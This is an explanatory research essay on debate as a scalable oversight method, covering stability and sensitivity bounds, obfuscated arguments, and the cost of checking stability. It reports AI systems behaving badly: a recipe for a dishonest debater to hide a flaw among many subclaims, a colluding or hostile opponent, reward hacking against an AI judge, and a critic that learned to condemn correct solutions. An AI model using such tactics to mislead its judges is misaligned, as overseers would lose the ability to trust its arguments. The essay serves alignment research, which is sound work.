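If a single loss in 439 debates is enough to reject Alice's answer, an honest Alice has to win all of them. The completeness theorem guarantees this only because it models the judge as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, and whose answers Alice can predict. A human judge may be less consistent. If he makes a random error on 1% of questions, an honest Alice has only about a 1% chance of winning all 439 debates.

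Developers could instead count Alice's losses and reject her answer only if she loses too often. With a judge who errs at most 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses at most 1% of her debates, and a dishonest one loses at least 1.5%. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of debates. If the judge errs up to 2% of the time, the two ranges overlap, and no number of debates is sure to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one. The stability bound already guarantees nothing at that error rate, because with ρ = 4 and three levels, a 2% error rate at the bottom becomes a bound of 128% at the top.

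Alice can also lose the debate through her own mistakes. Suppose she correctly argues that a majority of 90 papers support a claim. She lists 60 as supporting it but has misjudged one, so only 59 do. Bob picks that paper in one debate out of 60, and over the two remaining levels he has at least a 1/16 chance of beating her on it. Over 439 debates, she has more than a one in three chance of losing at least once. Her conclusion would still hold if she had made 14 such mistakes, but she can lose because of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise assume that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, so both protocols have this limit.

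### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

The soundness guarantee of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is only an average, so an Alice who always sends the judge to line 500 of a proof can benefit when the bad line is elsewhere. Li and colleagues let Bob choose the path. He reaches the bad line with the same probability wherever it is, and Alice can't offset a lie on one question with her record on others. Their protocol also covers a system that lies only on rare questions, provided the judge repeats the debate enough times on those questions too.

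The two protocols also differ in what happens when some questions have no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium, but their theorem allows very few questions without a stable argument. With ρ = 4 and three splits, guaranteeing that she is right on 95% of questions requires that at most one question in 25,600 lacks a stable argument, and that she fails to know her subclaims on at most one in 25,600. The limits are this strict because an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on a question with a stable argument but might lose far more on a question without one, so a few such losses could outweigh her gains on the rest. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a question without a stable argument is lost, but the guarantees for the other questions still hold.

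Li and colleagues also claim that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither can do better by playing differently, whatever the other does. This holds for Alice on any question where she has a stable argument and knows the answers, because honest play already wins her every debate. For Bob, the claim isn't strictly true in a single debate. If Alice always hides her lie in the seventh paper, a Bob who always picks the seventh paper catches her more often than one who follows the computed weights. Following the weights instead guarantees him a minimum chance of success against any Alice. Over enough repetitions the difference almost disappears, because he is nearly certain to catch a false answer either way.

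Even with this qualification, developers can write down Bob's whole strategy before training begins and leave it unchanged while Alice learns. Training her then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with no second player learning alongside her. This would avoid the difficulty in Guan and Hou's experiment, where Bob's probabilities hardly improved. The training signal would be weak, though, because if each question gets one debate, an Alice who lies can still win up to 63 times out of 64 with ρ = 4 and three levels. Li and colleagues offer no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether their protocol is easier to train with in practice.

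### Could the judge play Bob's part?

In this protocol, Bob solves a linear program and draws a subclaim at random. He needs only the combining rule and Alice's answers to do this, and the judge can see both. The soundness proof relies on nothing else that Bob might know, and an honest Alice wins against any Bob who follows the rules. A judge with a computer could therefore replace Bob, provided that Alice gives her answers before the draw. The computation might take a long time if the rule is complicated and has many subclaims, whether Bob or the judge does it.

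Li and colleagues merge Bob and the judge into a single checker, but only to prove that no protocol of this kind can work with far fewer questions to the judge. The quantity they use, fractional block sensitivity, also suits a judge working alone. Complexity theorists had already connected it with the number of questions a randomized verifier must ask to check a proof from an untrusted source.

Replacing Bob with a computer has advantages. A Bob who colluded with Alice could approve fragile arguments and pick only the subclaims that she had answered truthfully. A hostile Bob could report a false sensitivity and make an honest Alice lose, unless someone checked his arithmetic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object more broadly to relying on a second AI system. They doubt it is realistic to expect two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of them truthful,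 as debate requires.

Chen and colleagues therefore use a single prover. Their method works for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. In the simplest version, the AI system records every question it asks the judge and every answer, and commits to this record cryptographically so that it can't change it later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to its output. The verifier opens a few randomly chosen entries and asks the judge those questions directly. If the output tolerates errors in a fraction δ of the answers, the verifier needs on the order of 1/δ checks.

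This resembles Bob's random draw, but with equal weights. In the three-level vote, at least 15³ = 3,375 of the 729,000 endpoints must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so the probability that a uniform draw finds an error may be as low as 1/216. Bob's weights steer him away from the papers that Alice lists as unsupportive, which raises the minimum to 1/64. But Chen and colleagues need tolerance only in the computation as a whole, whereas Li and colleagues require a limit at every step. However, Chen and colleagues' prover must carry out and record the entire computation, while Alice only has to build the splits that the debate visits.

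### What the reduction to one prover shows

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that a verifier can't always check an AI system's output without learning the confidential data behind it, such as a patient's medical records. For some computations that depend on an oracle, this is impossible even if the verifier has somewhat more time than the computation took. They extend the result to debate by turning a debate into a protocol with one prover, in which the verifier runs both the honest opponent and the judge itself.

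The conversion preserves completeness because the original debate is complete against every opponent, including the honest one that the verifier runs. It preserves soundness because the honest opponent could already defeat a cheating prover. But the verifier has to do the opponent's work as well as the judge's, so he asks the oracle every question that either of them would have asked, and his running time is roughly the sum of theirs. The result covers only opponents who run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

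This is weaker than the claim that debate never needs an opponent. Chiesa and colleagues note that a second prover can make checking efficient where a single prover can't. An opponent who runs in polynomial time may still do far more work than a human judge could. For instance, doubly-efficient debate is an earlier protocol in which the debaters write out the whole argument. The judge answers only one question, but the debaters' work grows with q^d. If the judge took over the opponent's work, he would lose most of what he gained from the debate.

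In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the exchange requires much less work from the judge. Bob solves one linear program per level and never queries the oracle, so the judge takes on only that computation and still answers one question per debate. The judge still has to repeat the debate as often as before, because his chance of catching a lie each time remains as low as 1/ρ^d.

The conversion does not apply directly to prover-estimator debate because it requires one honest opponent who works against every cheating prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that for each Alice some suitable Bob exists, so a judge who wanted to take over Bob's part would first have to find a Bob suited to that Alice.

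### What a more capable Bob could add

If Bob has knowledge of his own, he could find flaws faster than by following the computed weights. Suppose he can identify a false subclaim 80% of the time at each of three levels. He then brings a false answer to the judge in 51% of debates, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 1 in 64 when he follows the weights. If he follows his own judgment in half the debates and the weights in the other half, he still has a guaranteed minimum of 1 in 128. He could also warn the judge when Alice's subclaims don't settle her claim. The combining rule is supposed to exclude such splits, but a judge may not notice them in a technical subject.

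These abilities matter most for fragile arguments, where the judge can't replace Bob with a random draw. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that some computations with an oracle can't be checked efficiently with a single prover. When a result depends on every oracle answer being correct, a verifier on his own has to check them all. Li and colleagues leave open whether debate could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol doesn't use.

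## The view that no check separates honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones

Bob can calculate how fragile an argument is, but he gets the same figure for a correct 100-step proof as for one with a single bad step that nobody can find. In both cases Alice claims that all 100 steps hold, so ρ is 100. An honest Alice loses if the rules reject such arguments, but a dishonest Alice survives 99 debates out of 100 if the rules accept them. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, before anyone had defined stability formally. They could see no way to distinguish a certain class of dishonest arguments from honest ones, and they believed that only arguments of this kind could justify many important decisions.

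### The debates on physics questions

Barnes and Christiano, then at OpenAI, tested debate with people playing the part of the AI systems. Two players who knew some physics debated a tricky puzzle, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The players were members of the research team and paid contractors, and the judges were recruited online. The first judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept the judges weaker than the players.

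When dishonest players found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules. In a puzzle about melting icebergs, for example, a player used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another. The researchers then let the opponent question one of the player's teammates, who had read the debate only up to the point where the player made the statement and so couldn't know which meaning would help the player later.

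Barnes and Christiano found no such fix for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest player would support the wrong answer with a tree of subquestions that all had reasonable-sounding answers. They published examples for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At least one answer in each tree had to be wrong, but at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easy way to find it except by checking every answer.

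For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew up partial trees for honest arguments. Each tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument laid out. At the endpoints, the two players' confidence differed by at most about 100% against 96%. One would expect gaps this small if the dishonest player spreads his doubt evenly. If he says that exactly one of 25 endpoints is wrong and he can't tell which, he gives each a 96% chance of being right. The judge's own view is closer to 100% than to 96% only if he is more than 98% sure of the claim, and smaller disagreements require even more confidence. Barnes and Christiano note that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest player, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

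Another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached an endpoint. The honest player would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular node, because the player had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To repair the argument, the player would have had to go back and account for gravity and for buoyancy in both water and air.

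### How to hide a flaw from oneself

Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest player can build such a tree without knowing where its flaw is. In the formal version, Alice wants to prove a false claim F. She picks some statement A that both debaters think is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. To defend the first, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these two new claims is false, depending on whether B is true. She splits the second claim in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of her four claims is now false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, each with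 a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

In a physics debate, the player instead picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be one an honest player might make. After enough repetitions, the player either is defending a true claim or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

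There is little evidence that this strategy works well in practice. Barnes and Christiano say that a dishonest debater can often use it successfully, but they give examples and no success rate. They had not systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an earlier account of the project, describes mostly internal trials, in which the team tested new rules on itself. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Barnes said that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at producing them with practice. She didn't think this should necessarily convince other people, though she was pessimistic herself.

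### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano use a simpler example to show why honest fragile arguments are hard to distinguish from dishonest ones. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has publicly identified. Two debaters disagree about whether it is prime.

The honest debater uses a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. He supports the test with a two-step proof: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

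The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors, and she also gives two steps. She claims that no prime factor lies below some number X, and that none lies between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Together these claims would settle the question, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. She picks X so that the factor is equally likely to lie on either side.

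In Barnes and Christiano's version, the second step covers every number above X. That doesn't quite work, because one of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it, so the honest debater would know to attack the first step if X is above the square root and the second step if X is below it. Ending the second step's range at the square root avoids this.

The honest debater now knows that one of the dishonest debater's steps is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, which would solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. He can only say that his own proof is good and so hers must contain an error, and she can say the same about his.

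If the debaters keep splitting the steps, both arguments end in a small claim that one debater calls correct and the other calls very likely correct. That claim is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, where it is wrong only if the debate happens to reach the factor. To tell the arguments apart reliably, the judge would have to check enough steps to be confident that the honest one contains no error. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the judge could check that many steps, a debate would be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their whole proofs and have an AI model trained to imitate a human check every line.

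Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring a huge number, so it means more if nobody finds an error in his proof. Barnes also told Filan that the proof isn't very long. A judge could learn to recognise arguments like the dishonest one and ban them. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about the physics trees, where they saw no comparable difference between honest and dishonest arguments. They added that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

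### Why rejecting fragile arguments is costly

Fragile arguments are a problem only when they are too long to search. If a flawed argument has only five steps, Bob can find a false one at least one time in five by picking at random. Barnes wrote in 2025 that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about which debater is dishonest.

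Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This could be because the opponent wouldn't have found it, because the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or because he knows only from an intuition that he can't explain to the judge.

They believe that many true beliefs meet all these conditions. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident in an answer even if she can't write an argument that a layperson could check and that would justify the same confidence. For example, a physicist may feel that a problem will have a cleaner solution if she thinks about energy instead of forces, because that has worked on many earlier problems. In a debate, she would have to justify this intuition or do without it, and either could make the argument much longer.

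Barnes discussed with Filan how an AI system might defend such a rule of thumb. It could say how well the rule worked on each half of its training data and invite the opponent to challenge either figure. But a system that has learned the rule efficiently will have discarded the details of how the rule performed on each example. Neither debater would remember them, so they couldn't reduce the argument to anything the judge could check.

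Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of a dishonest argument, but honest arguments can show either one. The first is that the argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the conclusion. An honest debater may also have to present different reasoning, because her own relied on concepts the judge doesn't have. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step being correct. A rule that excludes all long, fragile arguments will therefore exclude some true conclusions along with the false ones.

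This is an objection to completeness, not soundness. When Jacob Pfau asked Barnes about this in 2025, she said she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, because one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She therefore didn't dispute the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate, but she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

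Li and colleagues have since given part of this pessimism a formal basis. They consider protocols that can use human judgments only by asking people questions, with no access to how people reach their answers. They prove that any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flawed subclaim with constant probability. They conclude that theorists will have to relax this restriction on access to make further progress.

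Barnes and Christiano still thought that debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided person to follow. They had originally hoped that debaters could establish a conclusion by exploring a small part of an argument, even if the whole was exponentially large. They came to think that the whole argument might have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

### Barnes's two hopes

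In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes described two ways in which the problem might turn out to be manageable.

She first hoped that the problem might rarely come up. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, and she thought it plausible that her recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The recipe needs many relevant statements that neither debater knows much about, and two experts may not have enough of those in a subject they know well. Alternatively, most things a debater knows may have a compact and stable argument. In that case, the honest players in 2020 might only have needed more independent lines of evidence.

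Whether that would have helped depends on the length of each line of evidence. Suppose a claim has two separate ten-step derivations, and the combining rule accepts it if either one holds. Under the revised definition of stability, an adversary can corrupt one step in each derivation at the same time with probability 10ε, while keeping the error rate of each step at ε. So ρ is 10, the same as with one derivation. The second derivation doesn't help Bob either. If the claim is false, each derivation has at least one false step, and he still has to find it among ten. The honest players would have needed many short pieces of evidence rather than a few long derivations that agreed.

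Barnes's own counterexample to the idea that debaters usually have such arguments was unsupervised translation, which Christiano had described in *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020). He imagines an AI system that has read a great deal of English and Klingon, but no translations between them. It becomes fluent in both and in some sense learns what Klingon words mean, but no one speaks both languages, so no one can check. One debater then says that "qapla" means "great success", and the other says it means "minor success".

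The debaters could cite phrases that contain the word, but each would be only weak evidence. If 550 out of 1,000 uses fit "great success" better, then 50 mistakes would erase the majority, so ρ is 550/50 = 11. To interpret each phrase, the debaters would also have to agree on its other words, which may be just as hard. If those meanings depended on equally close votes, the factor would reach 11³ = 1,331 after three levels. The system also may not be able to retrieve the texts from which it learned the word, just as a bilingual person can't recall every sentence from which she learned a language. So an honest Alice might be unable to answer her own subclaims, whatever weights the combining rule gave them.

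Her second hope was for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would notice a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is correct, so if the proof of the primality test contained a mistake, they would know which part to examine. They have no similar concepts for deciding whether a factor lies above or below X. If a protocol could detect this difference, the judge could trust some honest arguments that are long and unstable. Even then, an AI system might know things for which it has no argument that people can understand.

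### The replies of Irving and Pfau

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He thought the experiments that followed the 2020 work were too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, so researchers had not done enough empirical work on the details. He wanted more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

Barnes wanted better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted experimenters to test whether a method gets the right answer with very high reliability, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small average improvement takes many debates, so experimenters can put few resources into each one, and the debates have to be shallow. But obfuscation requires long arguments, so an experiment made of shallow debates could show a clear benefit without obfuscation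 ever occurring.

Pfau considered it a priority to study how often debaters can find stable arguments. He already expected language models to transfer what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions, such as which experiment a researcher should run next, at least well enough to be usable. On this view, the practical value of debate depends on how hard it is to make this transfer more reliable.

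He proposed a dataset of "proof advice" problems as a proxy for research advice. A typical question would be whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. The dishonest debater can offer a valid proof that uses an unusual technique, so the debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer rather than which is correct. The experimenters know the right answer, but the reasons for it are matters of heuristics and research taste. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here, which is why the dataset would be a useful test of whether stable arguments are available outside subjects with clear rules.

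### What later experiments measure

Experimenters have run many debates since that exchange but have mostly measured whether debate produces right answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on 100 pairs of true and false statements about subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. Its results concern the judges' verdicts, and a correct verdict doesn't show whether the winning argument was stable, or whether the judge would have reached the same verdict against an opponent who hid a flaw.

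The experiments with AI debaters have a similar limitation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, used problems in code, logic and mathematics. They found that debate improved on having a single AI system argue its case, provided the judge was above a certain level of capability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics tasks with known answers. When they trained one model directly on an AI judge's scores, its accuracy soon peaked and then fell while the scores kept rising. Training with debate mitigated this. Accuracy is easy to measure on such tasks, but good results on them can't show how often stable arguments exist for questions such as Pfau's.

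One experiment did produce a completeness failure. In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), one copy of a model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. During training, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in emotive language, for instance by insisting that it was not a complete proof. Like the dishonest player in an obfuscated debate, the critic could win without identifying a real error. A stronger judge, which classified the solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, also came to reject more correct ones, though more slowly. The researchers mainly blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic for persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, give it no reason to be honest,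 and let it speak last. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the correct solutions had stable arguments.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of difficult problems with correct and flawed solutions in which experts have marked the errors. Researchers can use it to test whether an oversight method finds the actual mistake or merely guesses that something is wrong. But experts have already located every flaw in the collection, and obfuscated arguments are a problem because neither debater can locate the flaw.

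Estimating how often stable arguments exist would require questions with known answers and debaters who know those answers for reasons they can't easily spell out. The debaters would search for honest decompositions, and the experimenter would record the sensitivity and length of the best one they found for each question. Suitable questions are scarce. The debate games update reports difficulty finding datasets where quality is easy to score and large open models still have room to improve, because developers have already optimised their models for many of the easily scored ones.

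## Does checking stability cost less than answering the question?

To measure how stable an argument is, Bob has to solve the linear program over its sensitive blocks. A step with q subclaims has 2^q − 1 non-empty sets of subclaims, any of which could be a sensitive block. For the 90 papers that is about 10^27 sets, far too many to list. Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable but give no running time for the linear program.

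The program's running time depends on the combining rule and not on how hard the subclaims are, because Bob takes Alice's answers as given. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can see at once that the dishonest debater's conjunction of two claims has a sensitivity of 2, even though he might have to factor the number to find out which claim is false.

Alice does the work of answering. In the completeness theorem of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice needs time on the order of d × (T_D + q × T), where d is the number of levels, q the number of subclaims at each level, T_D the time she takes to split a claim, and T the time she takes to answer a subclaim. If she needs an hour for each paper, a debate with three levels of 90 papers takes her 270 hours. Bob's three checks require only three divisions, because he relies on her claimed answers. But stability is defined by the sensitivity at the correct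 answers, and to find that he would generally have to answer the subclaims first.

### Plain votes

Suppose a conclusion needs at least h yes votes and Alice claims a of them. To overturn her conclusion, a − h + 1 of those votes must be wrong, and any group of that size will do. Bob can therefore give every claimed yes vote the same weight, 1/(a − h + 1), and the sensitivity is

ρ = a / (a − h + 1).

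This gives the values found earlier, which were 4 for 60 papers out of 90 and q for a conjunction of q true steps. If Alice argues that the vote falls short, only errors among the no votes matter, and the sensitivity is (q − a)/(h − a).

The designers can't replace this check with a single test of the rule before the debate, because the rule's sensitivity depends on the answers. With 99 papers, the majority rule has a sensitivity of 1.98 if all of them support the claim and 50 if only 50 do. A test that covered every possible list of answers would have to allow for the sensitivity of 50, so majority voting would fail it.

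### Weighted and nested votes

A rule might give some studies more weight than others. Suppose that a conclusion holds if the studies in favour carry more than half of the total weight, and that Alice claims the support of all four studies on a question. The table shows two ways of dividing 100 points among them:

| Points per study | Smallest sensitive blocks | Bob's weights | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
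| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40+30; 40+20; 40+10; 30+20 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 |
| 42, 31, 18, 9 | 42+31; 42+18; 42+9; 31+18+9 | ⅔, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1⅔ |

The points hardly change, but the sensitivity falls from 2 to 1⅔. In the top row, the studies split into two halves of exactly 50 points, and the conclusion fails if both studies in either half are wrong. The bottom row has no such split, so any two sensitive blocks share a study.

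Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) analysed the same pair of linear programs in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, a paper on cooperative game theory. They asked how much an outside party must pay a group of players so that no subgroup gains by leaving. Their results apply to debate if we treat each claimed yes vote as a player, each sensitive block as a subgroup that could succeed alone, and Bob's weights as the payments. The "cost of stability" is the extra payment the group needs beyond the 1 it earns without help, so the sensitivity equals the cost of stability plus 1. For equal votes, their formula agrees with the one above.

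Their method avoids listing the sensitive blocks by using the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for linear programs. This algorithm needs only a procedure that takes a proposed set of weights and either confirms that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 or finds one that doesn't. Bob can do this by finding the lightest sensitive block, because if its weight is at least 1, so is the weight of every other sensitive block.

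For a weighted vote, this search is a knapsack problem. Bob has proposed a weight for each study, and he wants the set with the lowest total weight whose points are enough to overturn the conclusion. He can go through the studies one at a time and record the lowest total weight that reaches each possible number of points. With 90 studies worth up to 100 points each, his table has at most 810,000 entries, which a computer fills almost instantly.

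The table becomes too large if the points are numbers with dozens of digits. For such numbers, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the exact problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The coNP-complete problems are among the hardest in coNP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all cases of them.

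The proof uses the even split seen in the table. Suppose the points add up to 2K, and errors worth K points overturn the conclusion. If the studies can be split into two groups worth K points each, the sensitivity is 2. If they can't, every sensitive block has at least K + 1 points, so Bob can give each study its points divided by K + 1, for a total of 2K/(K + 1), which is less than 2. A method that always distinguished these two cases quickly could also quickly determine whether any list of numbers splits evenly, which is an NP-complete problem.

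With K equal to a million, however, Bob would be trying to distinguish a sensitivity of 2 from one of at most 1.999998, a difference that doesn't matter in a debate. Bachrach and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates the cost of stability to within any chosen percentage, in time that grows moderately with the number of players and the number of digits in their weights. It rounds the payments up to multiples of a small unit, which keeps the table small. Rounding up can't bring a sensitive block's total payment below 1, so the result is never too low.

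Bob can use such an estimate without losing the guarantees. If the limit is 4 and the estimate may be 1% too high, he accepts anything up to 4.04. An honest Alice who meets the limit still passes. If Alice is dishonest, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/4.04 at each level, or about 1/66 over three levels instead of 1/64.

Bachrach and colleagues mention an even simpler way of sharing out the payments, whose total is at most twice the minimum. Bob could, for instance, divide each study's points by the number of points needed to overturn the conclusion and cap the result at 1. But if he doubled the total at each of three levels, he might need eight times as many debates.

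The search for the lightest block also works when votes are nested, as long as each subclaim appears only once. Bob starts with the smallest weight that reverses each subclaim. To reverse a vote that passed with *a* yes answers when it needed *h*, he adds up the *a* − *h* + 1 smallest weights among those answers. He repeats this at each level up to the conclusion. In the drug example, the vote among the trials contributes 3/2 and safety contributes 1, which gives the sensitivity of 2.5 found earlier.

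### Steps with few subclaims

If a step has few subclaims, the rule can take any form. Bob can reverse each set of answers in turn, note which sets reverse the conclusion, and solve the program over those sets. Ten subclaims give 1,023 sets, twenty give about a million, and thirty give about a billion.

*Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives an algorithm for a closely related quantity, block sensitivity. This is the largest number of sensitive blocks, no two of which share a subclaim. In the drug example it is 2, because safety and one pair of trials are separate blocks and the remaining trial can't form another. The algorithm starts from a complete table of the rule's outputs, which has N = 2^q entries for q subclaims, and takes on the order of N^2.322 × log N steps to find the largest value over all possible lists of answers. For ten subclaims that is roughly 100 million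 steps, ignoring constant factors. Designers could likewise solve the linear program in advance for every list of answers to a narrow step, so that Bob would only have to look up the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues already require q to be constant, and their bound on Bob's size grows much faster with q than the number of sets he would try here does. Alice could replace a wide step with several narrow ones, but each extra level multiplies the error bound by ρ.

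A complete table is infeasible for wide steps, which makes it harder to compute certificate complexity, the number of answers one must see, in the worst case, to be sure of the conclusion. Aaronson notes that a computer can find this number from the full table in time polynomial in N, the size of the table, but that the problem is NP-complete if the function is given in another form.

### Rules of any form

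Now suppose that the combining rule can be any circuit that a computer can evaluate quickly. A wide step may then have an enormous number of sensitive blocks with no obvious pattern. If the step is unstable, there is still a short proof that it is. Li and colleagues don't discuss this proof, but it follows from a standard fact about linear programs. The program for ρ limits the total weight on each of the q subclaims, and a program with q such limits has a best solution in which at most q blocks have nonzero weight.

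So someone who has found those blocks can write them down with their weights, in a list of at most q entries. Anyone else can check the list in three steps:

1. Apply the rule once for each block to confirm that reversing it reverses the conclusion.
2. Confirm that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 together.
3. Add up all the weights and compare the total with the limit.

For the drug rule, the list contains the four smallest sensitive blocks with the weights found earlier. Their total of 2.5 proves that the argument exceeds a limit of 2.4, so the checker doesn't need to examine the other 11 sets. With 90 subclaims, the list has at most 90 entries out of 10^27 possible sets. The weights are also short to write down, since they solve at most q equations with coefficients of 0 or 1.

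Nobody knows a comparably short proof of stability that works for every rule. Alice could assign weights to the subclaims and assert that every sensitive block weighs at least 1, but someone would still have to check that this holds for every block. Bachrach and colleagues prove that this check alone is coNP-complete for weighted votes with very large weights.

For an arbitrary circuit, deciding whether ρ is within a limit is coNP-complete. The short proof of instability places the problem in coNP. One can show that it is as hard as any other problem in coNP by using satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. Satisfiability asks whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true. The debate papers don't include this argument either.

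Given any formula F, we first set all its variables to false. If that makes F true, the question is settled. If it doesn't, we make k copies of F, each with its own variables, where k is a whole number greater than the limit. For a limit of 4, five copies are enough. The variables are the subclaims, and the combining rule answers yes if at least one copy is true. Alice claims that every subclaim is false, so every copy is false and her conclusion is no.

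If no assignment of values makes F true, no set of errors can change the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 0. If some assignment does, the variables it sets to true form a sensitive block in each of the k copies of F. These blocks share no subclaims, so each can have a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is at least k. A fast test for stability would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability.

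The proof doesn't depend on having a rule whose conclusion never changes. Suppose we add one more subclaim that makes the answer yes whenever that subclaim is true. The sensitivity is then 1 if F can't be true and at least k + 1 if it can, and k can be as large as a thousand. Approximation doesn't help here as it did with weighted votes, because a fast method that could reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 1 from one of 1,001 or more would solve satisfiability.

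This is difficult because F can use the same variable in many places. When each subclaim appears only once, Bob can work out separately what it takes to reverse each part. When parts share subclaims, reversing an answer to change one part may undo a change in another, so he may have to search through combinations of answers.

Li and colleagues assume a "rather simple and efficient" combining rule that everyone accepts at the start. For checking stability, the rule's simplicity matters more than its efficiency. A computer can evaluate the rule with k copies of F quickly, in one pass through the formula, but computing its sensitivity may be infeasible. Evaluation applies the rule to one list of answers, while checking stability can mean considering every other list that would reverse the result.

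Fixing the rule in advance is not enough either, because in the formal definition the rule takes the claim and the subclaims as input along with the answers. The rule could therefore be a general program that evaluates whatever formula Alice has written into her claim. She would then effectively choose a new rule at every step, even though the designers had fixed the program.

Designers could prevent this because the rule can already reject a split outright. Li and colleagues use it to reject splits that people can't easily confirm. Designers could also use it to reject any wide split that isn't a plain, weighted or nested vote, and any other split with more than about twenty subclaims. Bob could then quickly check every remaining split. But an honest Alice whose evidence combines in a more complicated way would have to find another split or lose.

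### Comparison with other fields

In some fields, checking whether a conclusion is robust appears to be harder than reaching it. A Bayesian network is a model of how uncertain facts depend on one another. Suppose a doctor uses one to find the probability that a patient has a disease, and treats the patient if the probability exceeds some threshold. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes the same-decision probability, which here is the chance that the doctor would make the same decision after seeing the results of further tests.

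Deciding whether the probability of disease exceeds a threshold is complete for a class called PP. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes the standard PP problem as deciding whether most ways of setting a formula's variables make it true. Random sampling doesn't always settle this, because the majority can be so slim that detecting it would take exponentially many samples. Deciding whether the same-decision probability exceeds a threshold is complete for PP^PP, the class of problems that a PP machine can solve if it also gets instant answers to PP problems. Complexity theorists generally believe that this class is harder than PP, though nobody has proved it.

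The extra difficulty arises because the original problem has to be solved again for each possible set of test results. Thirty yes-or-no tests have about a billion possible sets of results, and the doctor would need a new probability of disease for each one. Bob's task is easier because when he reverses some of Alice's answers, he only has to apply the combining rule again. If he had to re-evaluate the subclaims each time, checking stability could easily take more work than answering the question. The same-decision probability also differs from ρ in that it averages over results according to how likely they are, while ρ allows for the worst arrangement of errors.

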